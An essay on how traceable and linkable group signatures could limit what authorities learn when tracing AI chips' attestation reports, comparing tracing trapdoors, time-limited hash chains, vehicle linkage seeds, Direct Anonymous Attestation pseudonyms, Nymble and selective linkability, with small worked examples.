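Suppose a verifier flags a report from June, and the authority wants to see the same chip's reports from the surrounding week. There are 28 of them, seven for each verifier. The trapdoor that finds them also matches the other 1,432 reports from that year and four new ones every day. If the chip runs for five years, the total comes to 7,300. The authority can tell the agents to look only at that one week, but the mathematics does not enforce this limit.

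Nobody can take the trapdoor back either. Even if the investigation clears the operator, each of the four verifiers may still have a copy, and the operator can't tell whether they have deleted it. The chip could rejoin the group with a new certificate and a new trapdoor to protect its future reports. Its old reports would stay traceable for as long as anyone kept them.

Opening a single report leaves the verifiers with a name at most, which is no help in recognising other signatures.

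The problem is worse if the authority publishes the trapdoor. Kiayias and colleagues point out that publishing it can revoke a member, and Ge and Tate suggest putting it on a revocation list so that verifiers recognise the member's future requests. If a thief had extracted a chip's key in September, every verifier could then reject reports made with it. But the chip's own genuine reports since January carry the same kind of tag. Verifiers who recorded arrival dates could still accept those reports, but anyone with access to an archive could now link them, so the victim would lose its anonymity for the whole period before the theft.

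The issuer also holds a trapdoor for every chip from the day it joins. If the manufacturer is the issuer, it has all 10,000 and can use them without anyone's permission. Running every trapdoor against every report would take at most 146 billion tests. At a millisecond each, a thousand processors could finish in under two days and identify the signer of every report in the archive. Anyone who stole a copy of the enrolment records could do the same.

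### Can another way to lift anonymity protect privacy?

Kiayias and colleagues' central claim is that a system with more ways to revoke privacy can protect privacy better, which they admit "may sound paradoxical." In their argument, an authority has identified a suspect and needs the suspect's whole history. Without tracing, it would have to open all 14,600,000 reports in the archive. Tracing identifies only the 1,460 reports from the suspect's chip, and no other chip's reports are opened.

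The argument works if the authority would otherwise open every report, but it might instead open only the suspicious one. In that case, adding a tracing trapdoor raises the number of exposed reports from 1 to 1,460.

One can estimate how often full openings would have to happen for tracing to come out ahead. Let p be the chance that an authority without a tracing tool would open the whole archive, and suppose that otherwise it opens one report. On average it exposes

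p × 14,600,000 + (1 − p) × 1

reports per investigation. An authority that always traces exposes 1,460. The two are equal when p is about 0.0001, or one investigation in 10,000.

If the number of investigations stays the same, as the estimate assumes, this looks like strong support for the claim, since an authority would need great restraint to open the whole archive less often than that. But an authority might trace a chip on suspicions that would never have led it to open the archive, because tracing one chip sounds modest, while opening 14,600,000 reports from 40 operators would be hard to justify to a court or a treaty council. The estimate also leaves out the reports the chip has yet to send, and it treats a report from a false suspect as no more serious than any other.

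Adding Reveal and Trace doesn't remove the opening key, so an authority could still read the whole archive. Reveal and Trace help only if the authority is willing to use them instead, or if someone else can stop the authority from using the opening key.

So the claim holds under conditions that the 2004 scheme can't enforce. A tracing trapdoor protects the other operators if an authority is entitled to a suspect's complete history and would otherwise search everybody's reports to get it. If the authority would have been satisfied with one name, the trapdoor reduces the suspect's privacy without protecting anyone else.

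### Smaller assumptions and larger signatures

Reveal and Trace still appear in work that came after the original construction. *Lacan* (2026), a design for holding users of anonymous networks accountable, lists both among the algorithms of the traceable signature it builds on.

Kiayias and colleagues prove their signatures secure by treating a hash function as if it were perfectly random. In 2009, Libert and Yung published the first efficient traceable signature scheme that doesn't rely on this idealisation. Each of their signatures takes less than 2.6 kilobytes, or up to 3 kilobytes in a version that stays anonymous even against an attacker who can have other signatures opened. Storing a year of the smaller signatures for the example fleet would take about 38 gigabytes, which is trivial for a cloud company.

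With their proofs, anyone can rework the proof in a valid signature into a different-looking one that is also valid. A mischievous verifier could turn one of the suspect's reports into a hundred, all of which would pass the trace. But the message and the tag stay the same, so agents can avoid this problem by counting distinct tags instead of files.

A large quantum computer could break both schemes by working out the power to which T5 must be raised to give T4. In the scheme by Kiayias and colleagues, that power is the trapdoor. An archive that is safe today could therefore become traceable decades later without any authority's consent. This may worry a state more than a company, since military programmes stay sensitive for longer.

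### A tag that should survive quantum computers

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Signatures from Lattices*, offer what they describe as the first traceable signature with complete security against quantum attackers. Their tag is

t = M·x + e

where all calculations are modulo a prime q. Here x is the chip's trapdoor, now a list of numbers, M is a table of random-looking numbers that changes with every signature, and e is a list of small random errors. The signature includes a short random string, and anyone can hash it to recover M. To trace, an agent subtracts M·x from t. If only small numbers remain, the chip with trapdoor x signed.

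For example, let q = 97, let x be the single number 20 and allow errors up to 2 in either direction. The chip gets M = (13, 58, 71) and multiplies each entry by 20 modulo 97, which gives (66, 93, 62). It adds the errors (1, −2, 0) and puts t = (67, 91, 62) into the report. An agent with the trapdoor 20 subtracts (66, 93, 62) from t and gets (1, −2, 0), which is within the allowed error, so the report matches. An agent with another chip's trapdoor, say 33, subtracts (41, 71, 15) and gets (26, 20, 47), where every entry is far above 2.

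The errors protect the trapdoor, because without them anyone could solve the equations for x. When a long enough list replaces the single number 20, finding x despite the errors is the learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers. Tran and colleagues prove that another chip's trapdoor has only a negligible probability of passing the test by accident.

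The scheme also changes who holds the trapdoors. The chip computes x from its own secret and gives the issuer only an encrypted version to certify. The opening authority can decrypt this version to trace the chip, but the issuer can't. This follows a model by Blazy and Pointcheval. It suits AI chips better than the 2004 arrangement because a manufacturer could certify 10,000 chips without being able to trace any of them. The opening authority can still recover every trapdoor with one key.

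The trapdoor is still as unlimited as before, because x is not tied to a date or recipient. Tran and colleagues consider this useful. In their example of illegal trading, the administrator and other users should be able to invalidate a trader's past transactions as well as future ones.

They also found a serious flaw in the only earlier lattice scheme, which Preethi and Amberker published in 2020. Its tag depends only on the member's secret, so all of a member's signatures carry the same tag. It is as if chip A always chose k = 5 and put (9, 16) in each of its 1,460 reports. A verifier could sort the archive by tag and link each chip's reports without any trapdoor, much as it can with today's serial numbers.

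Making the signatures resistant to quantum computers would probably make them larger. Tran and colleagues give the length of their signatures only as a growth rate, λ³ log³ λ, where λ is the security level in bits, and not in kilobytes. At that rate, going from 128 to 256 bits would make a signature about twelve times longer. For comparison, they put the best lattice group signatures without tracing at a few hundred kilobytes for a group of about a million. At 300 kilobytes each, a year of reports from the example fleet would fill over four terabytes. Data centres could store that, but generating such signatures might strain the small security processor inside a chip.

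Better engineering may not remove another limit. Tran and colleagues say a result by Park and Sealfon potentially suggests that traceable signatures can reach at most selfless anonymity, meaning that a signature stays anonymous only while the signer's own secrets stay hidden. Full anonymity, a stronger property, would protect old signatures even from someone who had obtained the signer's key. The difficulty seems to be that a chip that can claim an old report using only its long-term key must be able to recognise that report, and so can anyone who copies the key.

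The 2004 scheme has this weakness because the trapdoor is part of the chip's certificate, and the lattice scheme has it because the trapdoor follows from the chip's secret. If an operator sold a used chip and the buyer extracted its key, the buyer could search any archive it had access to and find every report there that the chip had made for its previous owner. The buyer could do this without an authority releasing the trapdoor, and the seller would have no way of finding out.

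## Can a trace be limited to a stretch of time?

A chip's tracing trapdoor never changes, so the buyer of a used chip could use it to search years of archives. If the chip used a different secret each day, someone who obtained one day's secret would not necessarily be able to trace the chip on other days. Such schemes divide time into fixed periods called epochs, such as a day, and tie every tag to one epoch.

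The days of the example fleet's year are numbered from 0 to 364. If the authority decides on day 100 to trace a chip, the secret it releases could cover any of four periods.

| Reach | Days exposed | Reports identified in the year | Reports after the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 to 364 | 1,460 | Exposed |
| Forward only | 100 to 364 | 1,060 | Exposed |
| Backward only | 0 to 99 | 400 | Anonymous |
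| Closed window | 100 to 129 | 120 | Anonymous |

The plain tracing trapdoor always exposes all of a chip's reports. A forward-only trace has backward unlinkability, which means reports made before the disclosure stay anonymous.

### A chain of daily secrets

The simplest way to get forward reach is a hash chain. The chip and the issuer share a random starting secret s_0 for day 0, and they compute each later secret by hashing the one before:

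s_j = H(s_(j−1))

The chip then makes its tags on day j with s_j instead of a permanent trapdoor.

If the authority releases s_100, a verifier can hash it once to get s_101 and 264 times to get s_364. To get s_99, the verifier would have to find an input that hashes to s_100, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with a good hash function. The 400 reports from days 0 to 99 therefore stay anonymous.

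The chain also protects a chip's past reports from anyone who steals its current secret. If the chip overwrites its old secret every midnight, it holds only s_200 on day 200, so a buyer who extracts s_200 can't use it to find the chip's earlier reports in the archives. This works only if the chip stores nothing else that could be used to compute the old secrets.

The hash chain can also run backward in time. The issuer picks the secret for the last day, hashes it to get the secret for the day before, and repeats this down to day 0. Releasing the secret for day 99 then exposes days 0 to 99 but nothing later. However, the issuer has to fix the last day in advance, and the chip has to store a later day's secret to sign tomorrow. A thief who extracted that secret could compute all the earlier ones.

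In a forward chain, the authority can't end a trace once it has begun. If the investigation clears the operator on day 103, the verifiers can still compute s_104 and every later secret until the issuer gives the chip a new chain.

### Linkage seeds in vehicle certificates

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault et al., 2018) describes a system that uses hash chains to revoke cars' certificates. In January 2017, the US Department of Transportation proposed a rule that would make light vehicles broadcast their position and speed to each other in signed messages, up to ten times a second. To make a car hard to follow, the system gives it many short-lived certificates, for example 20 a week, and the car switches between them every few minutes. Revoking a year's supply one by one would add 1,040 entries to the revocation list. With hash chains, the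 list needs only two short secrets per car, called linkage seeds, along with some labels.

1. Two separate organisations, called linkage authorities, each pick a random 128-bit seed for the car.
2. For each new week, each authority hashes its seed together with its own identifier to get the next seed.
3. For each of the week's certificates, each authority uses the seed as a key to encrypt the certificate's number, which yields a random-looking value.
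4. The certificate authority combines the two values bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. It puts the result, the linkage value, into the certificate and signs it.

To revoke a car from week 30, the system publishes both of the car's seeds for that week. Other cars hash the seeds forward, recompute the linkage values for each week and ignore any message whose certificate contains one of those values. Nobody can use the published seeds to connect the car's certificates from weeks 0 to 29.

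The protection works only in whole weeks. If the system revokes the car on a Thursday, the seeds also expose the certificates it used from Monday to Wednesday. Waiting until the next week would avoid this but leave a misbehaving car unrevoked until then.

The system can also disclose less than a trace would. Before revoking anything, the investigating body can ask a linkage authority whether two suspicious certificates belong to the same car, and the authority can answer only yes or no. Brecht and colleagues strongly recommend limiting the number of these requests and auditing the request records. A regulator of AI chips could use the same kind of query to check whether one chip had produced two odd reports, without identifying the chip or finding its other reports.

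A linkage value is only nine bytes long, so two certificates could share one by chance. Brecht and colleagues expect about one such collision a year in a system of 250 million cars, and less than one a century involving a revoked car. Collisions would hardly ever happen in a fleet of 10,000 chips.

The car doesn't have to prove anything about its linkage value, because the certificate authority computed it. AI chips could work the same way. A chip that used a new certificate for every report would need 1,460 a year. A group signature replaces these certificates with a single credential, but the chip then computes its own tags, and the verifier needs proof that it computed them correctly.

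### A separate token for every day

Group signatures with such a proof came out of work on revocation. In verifier-local revocation, the group manager sends revocation information only to the verifiers, so signers don't have to do anything. In the 2004 scheme by Boneh and Shacham, each member has one revocation token, and a verifier rejects any signature that matches a token on its list. Tran and colleagues note that these tokens play the same role as tracing trapdoors. The tokens also link a member's old signatures in the same way.

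Nakanishi and Funabiki's *Verifier-Local Revocation Group Signature Schemes with Backward Unlinkability from Bilinear Maps* gives each member a separate token for every time interval to protect members who leave voluntarily or have their keys stolen.

For each day j, the manager publishes a random number h_j. A chip with the secret x has this token for the day:

B_j = h_j^x

For each report, the chip picks a random number d and computes the tag

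T4 = g^d

T3 = e(g^x, h_j)^d

Here e is a pairing, a function that takes two numbers and multiplies their exponents, so that e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab). A verifier who has the day's token checks whether e(T4, B_j) equals T3.

The test is easiest to follow using only the exponents. Suppose x = 3, h_100 has exponent 5 and h_101 has exponent 8. On day 100, the chip picks d = 4, so T4 has exponent 4 and T3 has exponent 3 × 5 × 4 = 60. The token for day 100 has exponent 3 × 5 = 15. Pairing it with T4 gives 4 × 15 = 60, which matches T3. On day 101, the chip picks d = 2, so T4 has exponent 2 and T3 has exponent 3 × 8 × 2 = 48. Pairing T4 with the day 100 token gives 2 × 15 = 30, which doesn't match T3. The day 101 token has exponent 3 × 8 = 24, so pairing it with T4 gives 2 × 24 = 48, which matches.

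With realistically large numbers, nobody can work out the exponents, so nobody can compute one day's token from another's. Unlike a hash chain, the scheme therefore protects later days as well as earlier ones. The trace continues after the revocation only because the manager chooses to publish a new token every day from then on. If the manager cleared the operator on day 103, it could stop publishing tokens, and the chip's reports from day 104 onward would stay anonymous.

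The manager can also stop on a date chosen in advance. Nakanishi and Funabiki say their scheme can easily be extended to exclude a member only for specific intervals. The manager could open an AI chip's reports from days 100 to 129 by publishing 30 tokens.

### What the chip has to prove

As in Kiayias and colleagues' scheme, the proof in each signature ties the tag to the chip's certificate. It also shows that the chip used the h_j for the day stated in the signed message. Otherwise, the chip could put a tag for day 99 into a report dated day 115 and escape a trace of days 100 to 129.

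The chip does the same amount of work to produce the proof however many days the system covers. A signature takes 362 bytes on the fairly small elliptic curves that Nakanishi and Funabiki assumed, so a year of reports from the example fleet would fill about 5.3 gigabytes.

The chip has to keep x, however, and every h_j is public, so a thief who extracts x can compute the token for any day. The paper's definition of anonymity excludes attackers who have the signer's key. Nakanishi and Funabiki give stolen keys as a reason for their design, but the design protects the victim's old reports from verifiers who read the revocation list, not from the thief.

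A hash chain could protect those reports from the thief too, but it makes the proof harder. Suppose the issuer certifies only the starting secret s_0. On day 100, the chip would have to prove that hashing s_0 100 times gives the secret in its tag. Proving 100 hashes in zero knowledge takes a lot of computation, and the chip would need to keep s_0, which it should have erased. The issuer could instead certify each day's secret in advance. The chip would store 365 certificates at the start of the year and delete one every midnight, and each report would only need to prove that the chip held a certificate for that day.

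### Opening and closing a window

With day-long epochs, a thirty-day window needs thirty tokens, which is manageable. If epochs last a minute, the same window needs 43,200 tokens, and the list grows with the number of chips it covers.

Two hash chains running in opposite directions might seem to limit a trace to a stretch of time. The chip would make each day's key from one value on a forward chain and one on a backward chain. To open days 100 to 110, the authority would release the forward value for day 100 and the backward value for day 110. A verifier could then compute the forward values from day 100 onward and the backward values up to day 110, so it would have both values only for the 11 days in the window.

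This fails when the authority opens a second window, such as days 200 to 210. The verifier can combine the forward value for day 100 with the backward value for day 210 and compute every key in between. This exposes 444 reports, although the authority meant to expose only the 88 in the two windows. The windows might belong to separate investigations, whose agents would only have to share the values they were given.

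The second sketch avoids the problem by using a binary tree. The issuer picks a random secret for the root. Each node has two children. One child's secret is the hash of the parent's secret with a 0 added, and the other's is the hash with a 1 added. After nine levels, the tree has 512 leaves, enough to give each day of the year its own key. Anyone with a node's secret can compute the keys for all the days below it, but can't compute its parent's secret or those in any other branch.

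To open days 100 to 129, the authority releases four secrets, for the nodes that cover

- days 100 to 103
- days 104 to 111
- days 112 to 127
- days 128 and 129.

A verifier derives the key for day 117 by starting from the node for days 112 to 127 and hashing down through the nodes for days 112 to 119, 116 to 119 and 116 to 117. Seven nodes cover days 100 to 110 and days 200 to 210 without revealing the keys for the 89 days in between.

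With 16-byte secrets, the tree shortens the release for the 30 days from 480 bytes to 64, which hardly justifies the added complexity. The tree saves much more with one-minute epochs, because a tree that covers every minute of the year has 20 levels and no window in it needs more than 38 nodes.

The chip would have to prove that its key for day 117 lies at the right leaf below the certified root. That takes nine hashes, compared with up to 364 in the chain. But the chip again needs the root secret to make the proof, so a thief could extract that secret and trace the chip on every day.

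### Published trees

Nakanishi and Funabiki's scheme includes a two-level tree, which needs no hashing. For the example fleet, it could divide the year into 20-day blocks, with a token for each block and another for each day. Every report would carry one tag for its block and one for its day. The manager could open days 100 to 129 with 11 tokens, one for the block from day 100 to day 119 and ten for the remaining days.

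The second tag adds 1,531 bits to each signature. Nakanishi and Funabiki say more levels are easy to add. If each level also added 1,531 bits, a full binary tree for the year would make each signature about 1.9 kilobytes long, and four tokens would open the 30 days. A designer can therefore avoid proofs about hashes by accepting longer reports.

Correia, Correia and Rodrigues (2023), in *Using Range-Revocable Pseudonyms to Provide Backward Unlinkability in the Edge (Extended Version)*, built and tested a system with a binary tree, again for cars. A manager gives each car a supply of pseudonyms, key pairs that the manager has signed. Each pseudonym is valid for one epoch, such as a day, which the system divides into slots as short as a second. When the car uses a pseudonym, it signs the label of every node on the path from the tree's root to the current slot and sends these signatures along.

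The manager revokes a pseudonym for part of the day by producing the signatures for the nodes that exactly cover that part and publishing their hashes. Suppose an hour has four slots of 15 minutes and the manager revokes the pseudonym from the second slot on. It publishes one hash for the second slot and one for the second half hour. If the car used the pseudonym in the first slot, it sent signatures for the root, the first half hour and the first slot, and none of their hashes is among those published.

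With five-minute slots, a car that needs access to two services a day carries two pseudonyms, while earlier systems could require 288. Correia and colleagues give the number of revoked credentials in this case as 16. Authentication took between 0.5 and 3.5 milliseconds in their prototype.

The saving depends on not knowing when a car will need its pseudonyms. The chips in the example report four times a day on a regular schedule, so four ordinary pseudonyms per day would be enough, and opening 30 whole days would take 120 entries. Range-revocable pseudonyms would help if the authority wanted to open only four hours of one day. The chip would still need a new pseudonym for every report, because two reports under the same pseudonym show the same public key.

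A tracing authority that adopts Correia and colleagues' revocation list should publish the full hashes, which the design allows, instead of a Bloom filter. Correia and colleagues store the hashes in this kind of filter, a compact table that sometimes shows a match where there is none. In one of their scenarios, about 6 in 1,000 valid requests would wrongly look revoked. This matters little for a car, which just tries another pseudonym. But the whole fleet of chips sends 1,200,000 reports in 30 days. At the same error rate, a trace of one chip would return its 120 reports and about 7,200 from other chips.

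### Deciding whom to trace in advance

In all these designs, the authority decides after the event which days to open, so it must be able to trace every chip from the start. *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* (Kohlweiss and Miers, 2015) proposes accountable tracing signatures, in which the group manager decides in advance. When it issues a member's certificate, it chooses whether that member will be traceable, and it must later disclose its choice. Until then, the member can't tell which it chose.

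The method uses an encryption scheme in which anyone can disguise a public key by raising both its parts to the same random power. As a small example with modulus 23, suppose the authority's public key is (2, 18), whose secret exponent, 6, it knows, and a neutral key is (2, 9), whose exponent nobody knows. The authority picks the random number 3. If it wants to trace the chip, it disguises its own key and certifies (8, 13). Otherwise, it disguises the neutral key and certifies (8, 16). With large numbers, the operator can't tell which kind of key the chip received.

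The chip encrypts its identity under this key in every report. The authority can decrypt the identity if the key was derived from the authority's own key, but nobody can if it was derived from the neutral key. When disclosure is due, the authority reveals the exponent, 3, and the operator raises both original keys to that power to see which result matches the key in its certificate.

A dishonest authority might disclose a false number and accuse the operator of swapping the key. *Accountable Tracing Signatures from Lattices* (Ling, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) therefore requires the authority to sign the disguised key together with the member's identity at enrolment. The signature also prevents members from choosing an untraceable key.

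In Kohlweiss and Miers's original scheme, a member's traceability can change between periods. Each certificate is valid for a named epoch, and the manager chooses again whether the member is traceable at each renewal, for instance when a customer pays a monthly phone bill. Ling and colleagues describe the authority making this choice only when a user joins, so users would have to enrol repeatedly for their version to do the same.

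Suppose the example fleet renewed its certificates every 30 days and the authority made one chip traceable for days 120 to 149. The authority could try its key on all 1,200,000 reports from that period, but only the suspect's 120 reports would reveal a name. The other chips would remain anonymous even to an authority with all its keys. Neither ordinary group signatures nor tracing trapdoors can provide this protection.

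But the window has to follow the renewal dates, and the authority has to choose it beforehand. If a suspicious report arrived on day 100 from a chip with an untraceable certificate, the authority could not open it, and could not start tracing until the certificate was renewed on day 120, unless the chip renewed early. Kohlweiss and Miers compare this to putting a GPS tracker on a car.

They also offer a version that can trace past signatures. At renewal, the member hands over the private key for its past signatures, encrypted under a key that the manager supplies. The manager can read it only if it supplied a key it can decrypt with, and again the member can't tell whether it did. This version works only if the member renews, so an operator who scrapped the chip before the next renewal would prevent its past signatures from being traced this way.

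Disclosure discourages abuse but doesn't prevent it. An authority could make all 10,000 chips traceable for a month, and the operators would find out only afterwards. Kohlweiss and Miers think detection is enough to deter mass surveillance. That seems plausible for a regulator that answers to a court, but less so between rival states, where one might accept the scandal to get a month of data on the other's chips. Ling and colleagues say their lattice version, which should resist quantum computers, is still far from practical.

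### Conduct before the discovery

Suppose an operator altered a chip's firmware on day 60 and a verifier noticed on day 100. A forward-only trace finds all the chip's reports from day 100 on, but the operator may have put the old firmware back by then. The trace misses the 160 reports the chip made during the 40 days it ran the altered version.

If the authority also has an opening key, it may be tempted to fill the gap by opening all 1,600,000 reports that the fleet sent in those 40 days. The strict limit on tracing would then lead to the bulk search that tracing was supposed to replace. A closed window from day 60 to day 99 would expose only the suspect's reports, but to release that window after the event, someone must have kept a secret that covers those days.

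### Who kept the starting secret?

Earlier periods stay protected from a trace only while the secrets that could be used to recompute them are safe. In the vehicle system described by Brecht and colleagues, the linkage authorities keep the initial seed. Outsiders who see the published seeds for week 30 learn nothing about week 29, but the two authorities together can compute the linkage values for every week from week 0 onward.

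Splitting the seeds between two organisations helps less than it might appear. The certificate authority stores the two values that went into each linkage value, and each linkage authority can recognise its own. With the certificate authority's records, one linkage authority can tell whether two old certificates belonged to the same car, even if the other has erased its seeds.

The tree-based system has a similar weakness. Correia and colleagues' manager can re-create every pseudonym from the client's secret identifier, the epoch and a counter. They run the sensitive part of the manager inside a protected area of the processor and assume it doesn't collude with the verifiers. In Nakanishi and Funabiki's scheme, the manager generates each member's x and can compute all of that member's tokens.

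An issuer of AI chips could keep only the current link of each chain and overwrite it every midnight. Nobody could then obtain the earlier secrets from it, whether by court order or by theft. However, nobody can prove that they have destroyed every copy of a secret, and backups often remain after the original is deleted, so an operator who distrusts the issuer has little reason to believe that the secrets are gone. Accountable tracing is stronger here, because for an untraceable period the authority never has a secret to erase.

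If the issuer erases the old secrets, it can no longer trace the 160 reports from days 60 to 99. As a compromise, it could keep secrets for a fixed time, say 90 days, and then erase them. The authority could then investigate recent conduct, while older reports would become permanently anonymous.

### Which day did the chip sign?

A window is defined by dates, so it is only as reliable as the clocks that supply them. The chip proves that its tag belongs to the day stated in the report, but not that the stated day is correct. If an operator could set the chip's clock back from day 115 to day 99, the report would carry a valid tag for day 99, and a trace of days 100 to 129 would miss it.

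An honest verifier can catch this by accepting only tags for the current day. The nonce also helps, because the chip must have signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce and before the report arrived. But both of those times come from the verifier's records. A verifier working with the operator could accept the wrong tag and store the report as one from day 99, and someone searching the archive later couldn't tell.

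Correia and colleagues assume that clocks agree only roughly. Small errors are harmless when an epoch lasts a day, though reports sent close to midnight may carry either day's tag. But if an epoch lasts a minute, an error of a minute puts a report in the wrong epoch, and the authority has to open slightly more than it wants or risk missing a report.

A report's date may also differ from the date of the activity it describes. If chips eventually report on training runs, a chip might finish a run on day 129 and sign the report on day 131. An authority that wanted to know what the chip did up to day 129 would have to extend the trace to at least day 131, which would also expose anything else the chip reported in those extra days.

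## Can a trace be limited to one verifier?

A trace limited to certain days still covers every verifier's archive. Suppose verifier 1 complains about a report and the authority releases keys for days 100 to 129. Those keys match 30 reports in verifier 1's archive and 90 in the archives of the other three verifiers, which never complained. A plain tracing trapdoor would match all 1,460 reports from the year.

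The verifiers could include a customer checking a rented GPU, a domestic regulator, and a treaty body that includes a rival state. An operator might let the customer trace the GPU it rents, but object if the rival could use the released information to trace that GPU through the treaty body's archive. To prevent the rival from doing so, the tag in each report has to depend on which verifier receives the report.

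### A different pseudonym for each verifier

Tags of this kind come from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in many PCs. *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) presents a scheme that lets a TPM prove it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, adopted the scheme. It is a group signature that nobody can open, but the chip and the verifier can agree to make the chip's signatures linkable to one another.

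Each chip has a secret number f, which the issuer certifies without learning it. A hash function turns the verifier's name into a number, the base, and the chip raises the base to the power f:

N = H(name)^f

The result is the chip's pseudonym at that verifier. The signature includes a zero-knowledge proof that the chip used the f from its certificate.

With modulus 23, suppose verifier 1's name hashes to 4 and verifier 2's to 9.

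| | Pseudonym at verifier 1 | Pseudonym at verifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A (f = 3) | 4^3, which leaves 18 | 9^3, which leaves 16 |
| Chip B (f = 7) | 4^7, which leaves 8 | 9^7, which leaves 4 |

Every report that chip A sends to verifier 1 carries 18, so verifier 1 can link them. But if the two verifiers compare lists, they can't tell whether 18 belongs with 16 or with 4. With large numbers, this follows from the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which also protects the tags in Kiayias and colleagues' scheme. Direct Anonymous Attestation relies on this assumption for anonymity, as Camenisch (2007) confirms in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*.

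The hash is also essential. If verifier 2 could choose its own base, it might pick 4^2 = 16. Chip A's pseudonym would then be 16^3, which leaves a remainder of 2. Verifier 2 could get the same 2 by squaring the 18 on verifier 1's list, and so link the two pseudonyms. When both bases come from hashing names, nobody knows a power that connects them.

Only the chip knows f, so an authority trying to trace a seized chip could not tell verifier 1 to look for 18. A designer could change this by giving each chip a separate tracing secret x that the authority also holds. The authority would release H(name)^x for verifier 1's name. Verifier 1 could then recognise the chip's reports, but it couldn't compute the pseudonym the chip uses with any other verifier.

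Direct Anonymous Attestation has a way to expose a chip at every verifier. If someone extracts a TPM's secret key, f, and publishes it, each verifier can compute the chip's pseudonym under that verifier's name and reject reports that carry it. Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues point out in *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability* that this check needs the secret key, which the issuer doesn't have. The issuer therefore can't add a chip's key to the list of exposed keys by itself.

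Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) adds a way to block a chip whose key has not leaked. *Subversion-Resilient Enhanced Privacy ID*, by Faonio, Fiore and colleagues, explains that a suspicious signature can go on a revocation list, after which every signer must prove that its own key produced none of the signatures on the list. The chip that made the suspicious signature can't prove this, so its new signatures are rejected. Nobody learns which chip it is or links its old signatures. This would suit an authority that only wanted to exclude a chip, but every honest chip has to do extra work. A signature contains 8 + 5n group elements, where n is the number of signatures on the list, so a list of 100 raises the total from 8 to 508.

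EPID signatures in this basic form cannot be linked to each other. The version in Intel's SGX, a protected area inside its processors, also offers pseudonyms that stay the same whenever the same agreed name is used.

AI chips don't sign reports this way today, but engineers have long experience with the method. In *Anonymous Attestation Using the Strong Diffie Hellman Assumption Revisited*, Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann (2016) reported that it was already in millions of chips, and they found errors in the security proofs of several later variants. Bernhard and colleagues showed that the original proof also had a gap, because it would still have held if the linking procedure had matched all signatures or none. Smyth, Ryan and Chen, in *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, found and repaired a privacy flaw in the original protocol that an attacker could exploit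 just by listening. Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, in *One TPM to Bind Them All*, then found that the interfaces of the newer TPM 2.0 weakened security by giving access to calculations with the chip's secret key. A treaty body could build on this work, but it should choose a corrected version and have the chip's interfaces checked along with the mathematics.

### Linking before anyone is suspected

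If the base depends only on the verifier's name, verifier 1 can sort its 3,650,000 reports into 10,000 piles of 365 at any time, without a complaint or an authority's permission. Camenisch's *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* says this drastically reduces the privacy of honest users. If an operator accidentally sent one report from an address that identified the operator, verifier 1 would know who had sent the other 364 in the pile.

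In return, the verifier can count chips, which plain group signatures don't allow. If 250 reports arrive in a day under 250 pseudonyms, they come from 250 certified keys. A pseudonym that appears far too often suggests that someone has copied its key to other machines.

Camenisch proposed a way to check how often a chip reports without letting the verifier follow it:

1. The chip shows its pseudonym to a checker, which looks up how often it has appeared. The checker can be a separate body or the verifier itself.
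2. If the chip is within its limit, the checker issues a one-time certificate through a protocol that prevents it from recognising the certificate later.
3. The chip sends its report with the certificate and a pseudonym made from a random base.

The certificate also depends on a secret inside the chip, so the operator can't pass it to another machine. If each chip could get only one certificate a day for verifier 1, valid only on that day, verifier 1 would know that its 10,000 daily reports came from 10,000 different keys, but it couldn't link Monday's reports with Tuesday's. To trace a suspect later, it would need a separate tag in each report.

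### Complaints in Nymble

*Nymble* (Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues, 2011) presents a system in which linking starts only after a complaint. It was meant for websites such as Wikipedia, which sometimes block all users of Tor, a network that hides internet addresses, because a few of them vandalise pages. Nymble lets a site block a vandal without learning who it is.

The system divides time into windows, such as a day, and each window into short periods, such as five minutes.

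1. A Pseudonym Manager checks the user's internet address and issues a pseudonym for the window. It doesn't learn which sites the user will visit.
2. A Nymble Manager combines the pseudonym, the site's name and the window with its own secret key to make a starting seed. It hashes the seed forward to get one for each period, and derives a ticket from each seed.
3. The user shows the site the ticket for the current period. To the site, tickets from different periods look unrelated.
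4. If the site complains about a ticket, the Nymble Manager gives it that user's seed for the current period. The site can hash it forward and recognise the user's tickets until the window ends.

Suppose AI chips used this system with a window from day 100 to day 129 and one period per day. On day 110, verifier 1 complains about a report from day 105. It receives a seed that lets it recognise 20 reports, one for each day from 110 to 129. The reports from days 106 to 109 stay unlinked, as do reports at other verifiers and in later windows.

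Tsang and colleagues think sites can be free to complain for any reason, because a complaint reveals so little. If a site complains twice about the same user, the manager answers the second complaint with a random seed, so the site can't tell that both concern one person. Users can also download the site's signed blacklist before they show a ticket, and anyone on it can leave without being linked. An AI chip that has to report every day couldn't leave this way, because failing to report would break the rules.

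Nymble is also better at blocking than at investigating, because the released seed doesn't show the authority what the chip did before the complaint. The Nymble Manager can recompute the earlier seeds from its secret key, so this limit holds only as long as it refuses to release them. If the two managers combine their records, they can also find out which user visits which site.

### Linking a chosen batch

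Garms and Lehmann, in *Group Signatures with Selective Linkability*, let the verifier choose which signatures to link after they are made. Their example is people uploading blood pressure readings from activity trackers. A few high readings from different people may be harmless, but the same readings from one person could be alarming. Similarly, one failed check on each of five AI chips might be a glitch, but five failed checks on one chip would deserve an investigation.

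Each signature contains a value that belongs to the signer, encrypted with fresh randomness under the key of a party called the converter. The verifier picks a batch of signatures, adds its own layer of encryption and sends the batch to the converter. The converter removes its layer while the verifier's layer still hides the values. It then raises every value to the same random power, new for each batch, and returns the values shuffled. When the verifier removes its own layer, signatures from the same signer yield the same number.

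In a small example with modulus 23, suppose chip A's value is 18 and chip B's is 8. For one batch the converter picks the power 3, so all of chip A's reports show 13 and all of chip B's show 6. For the next batch it picks 5, and the numbers become 3 and 16. The verifier can link reports within each batch but can't use the numbers to link reports across batches. The converter doesn't learn the signers' names or the contents of the reports.

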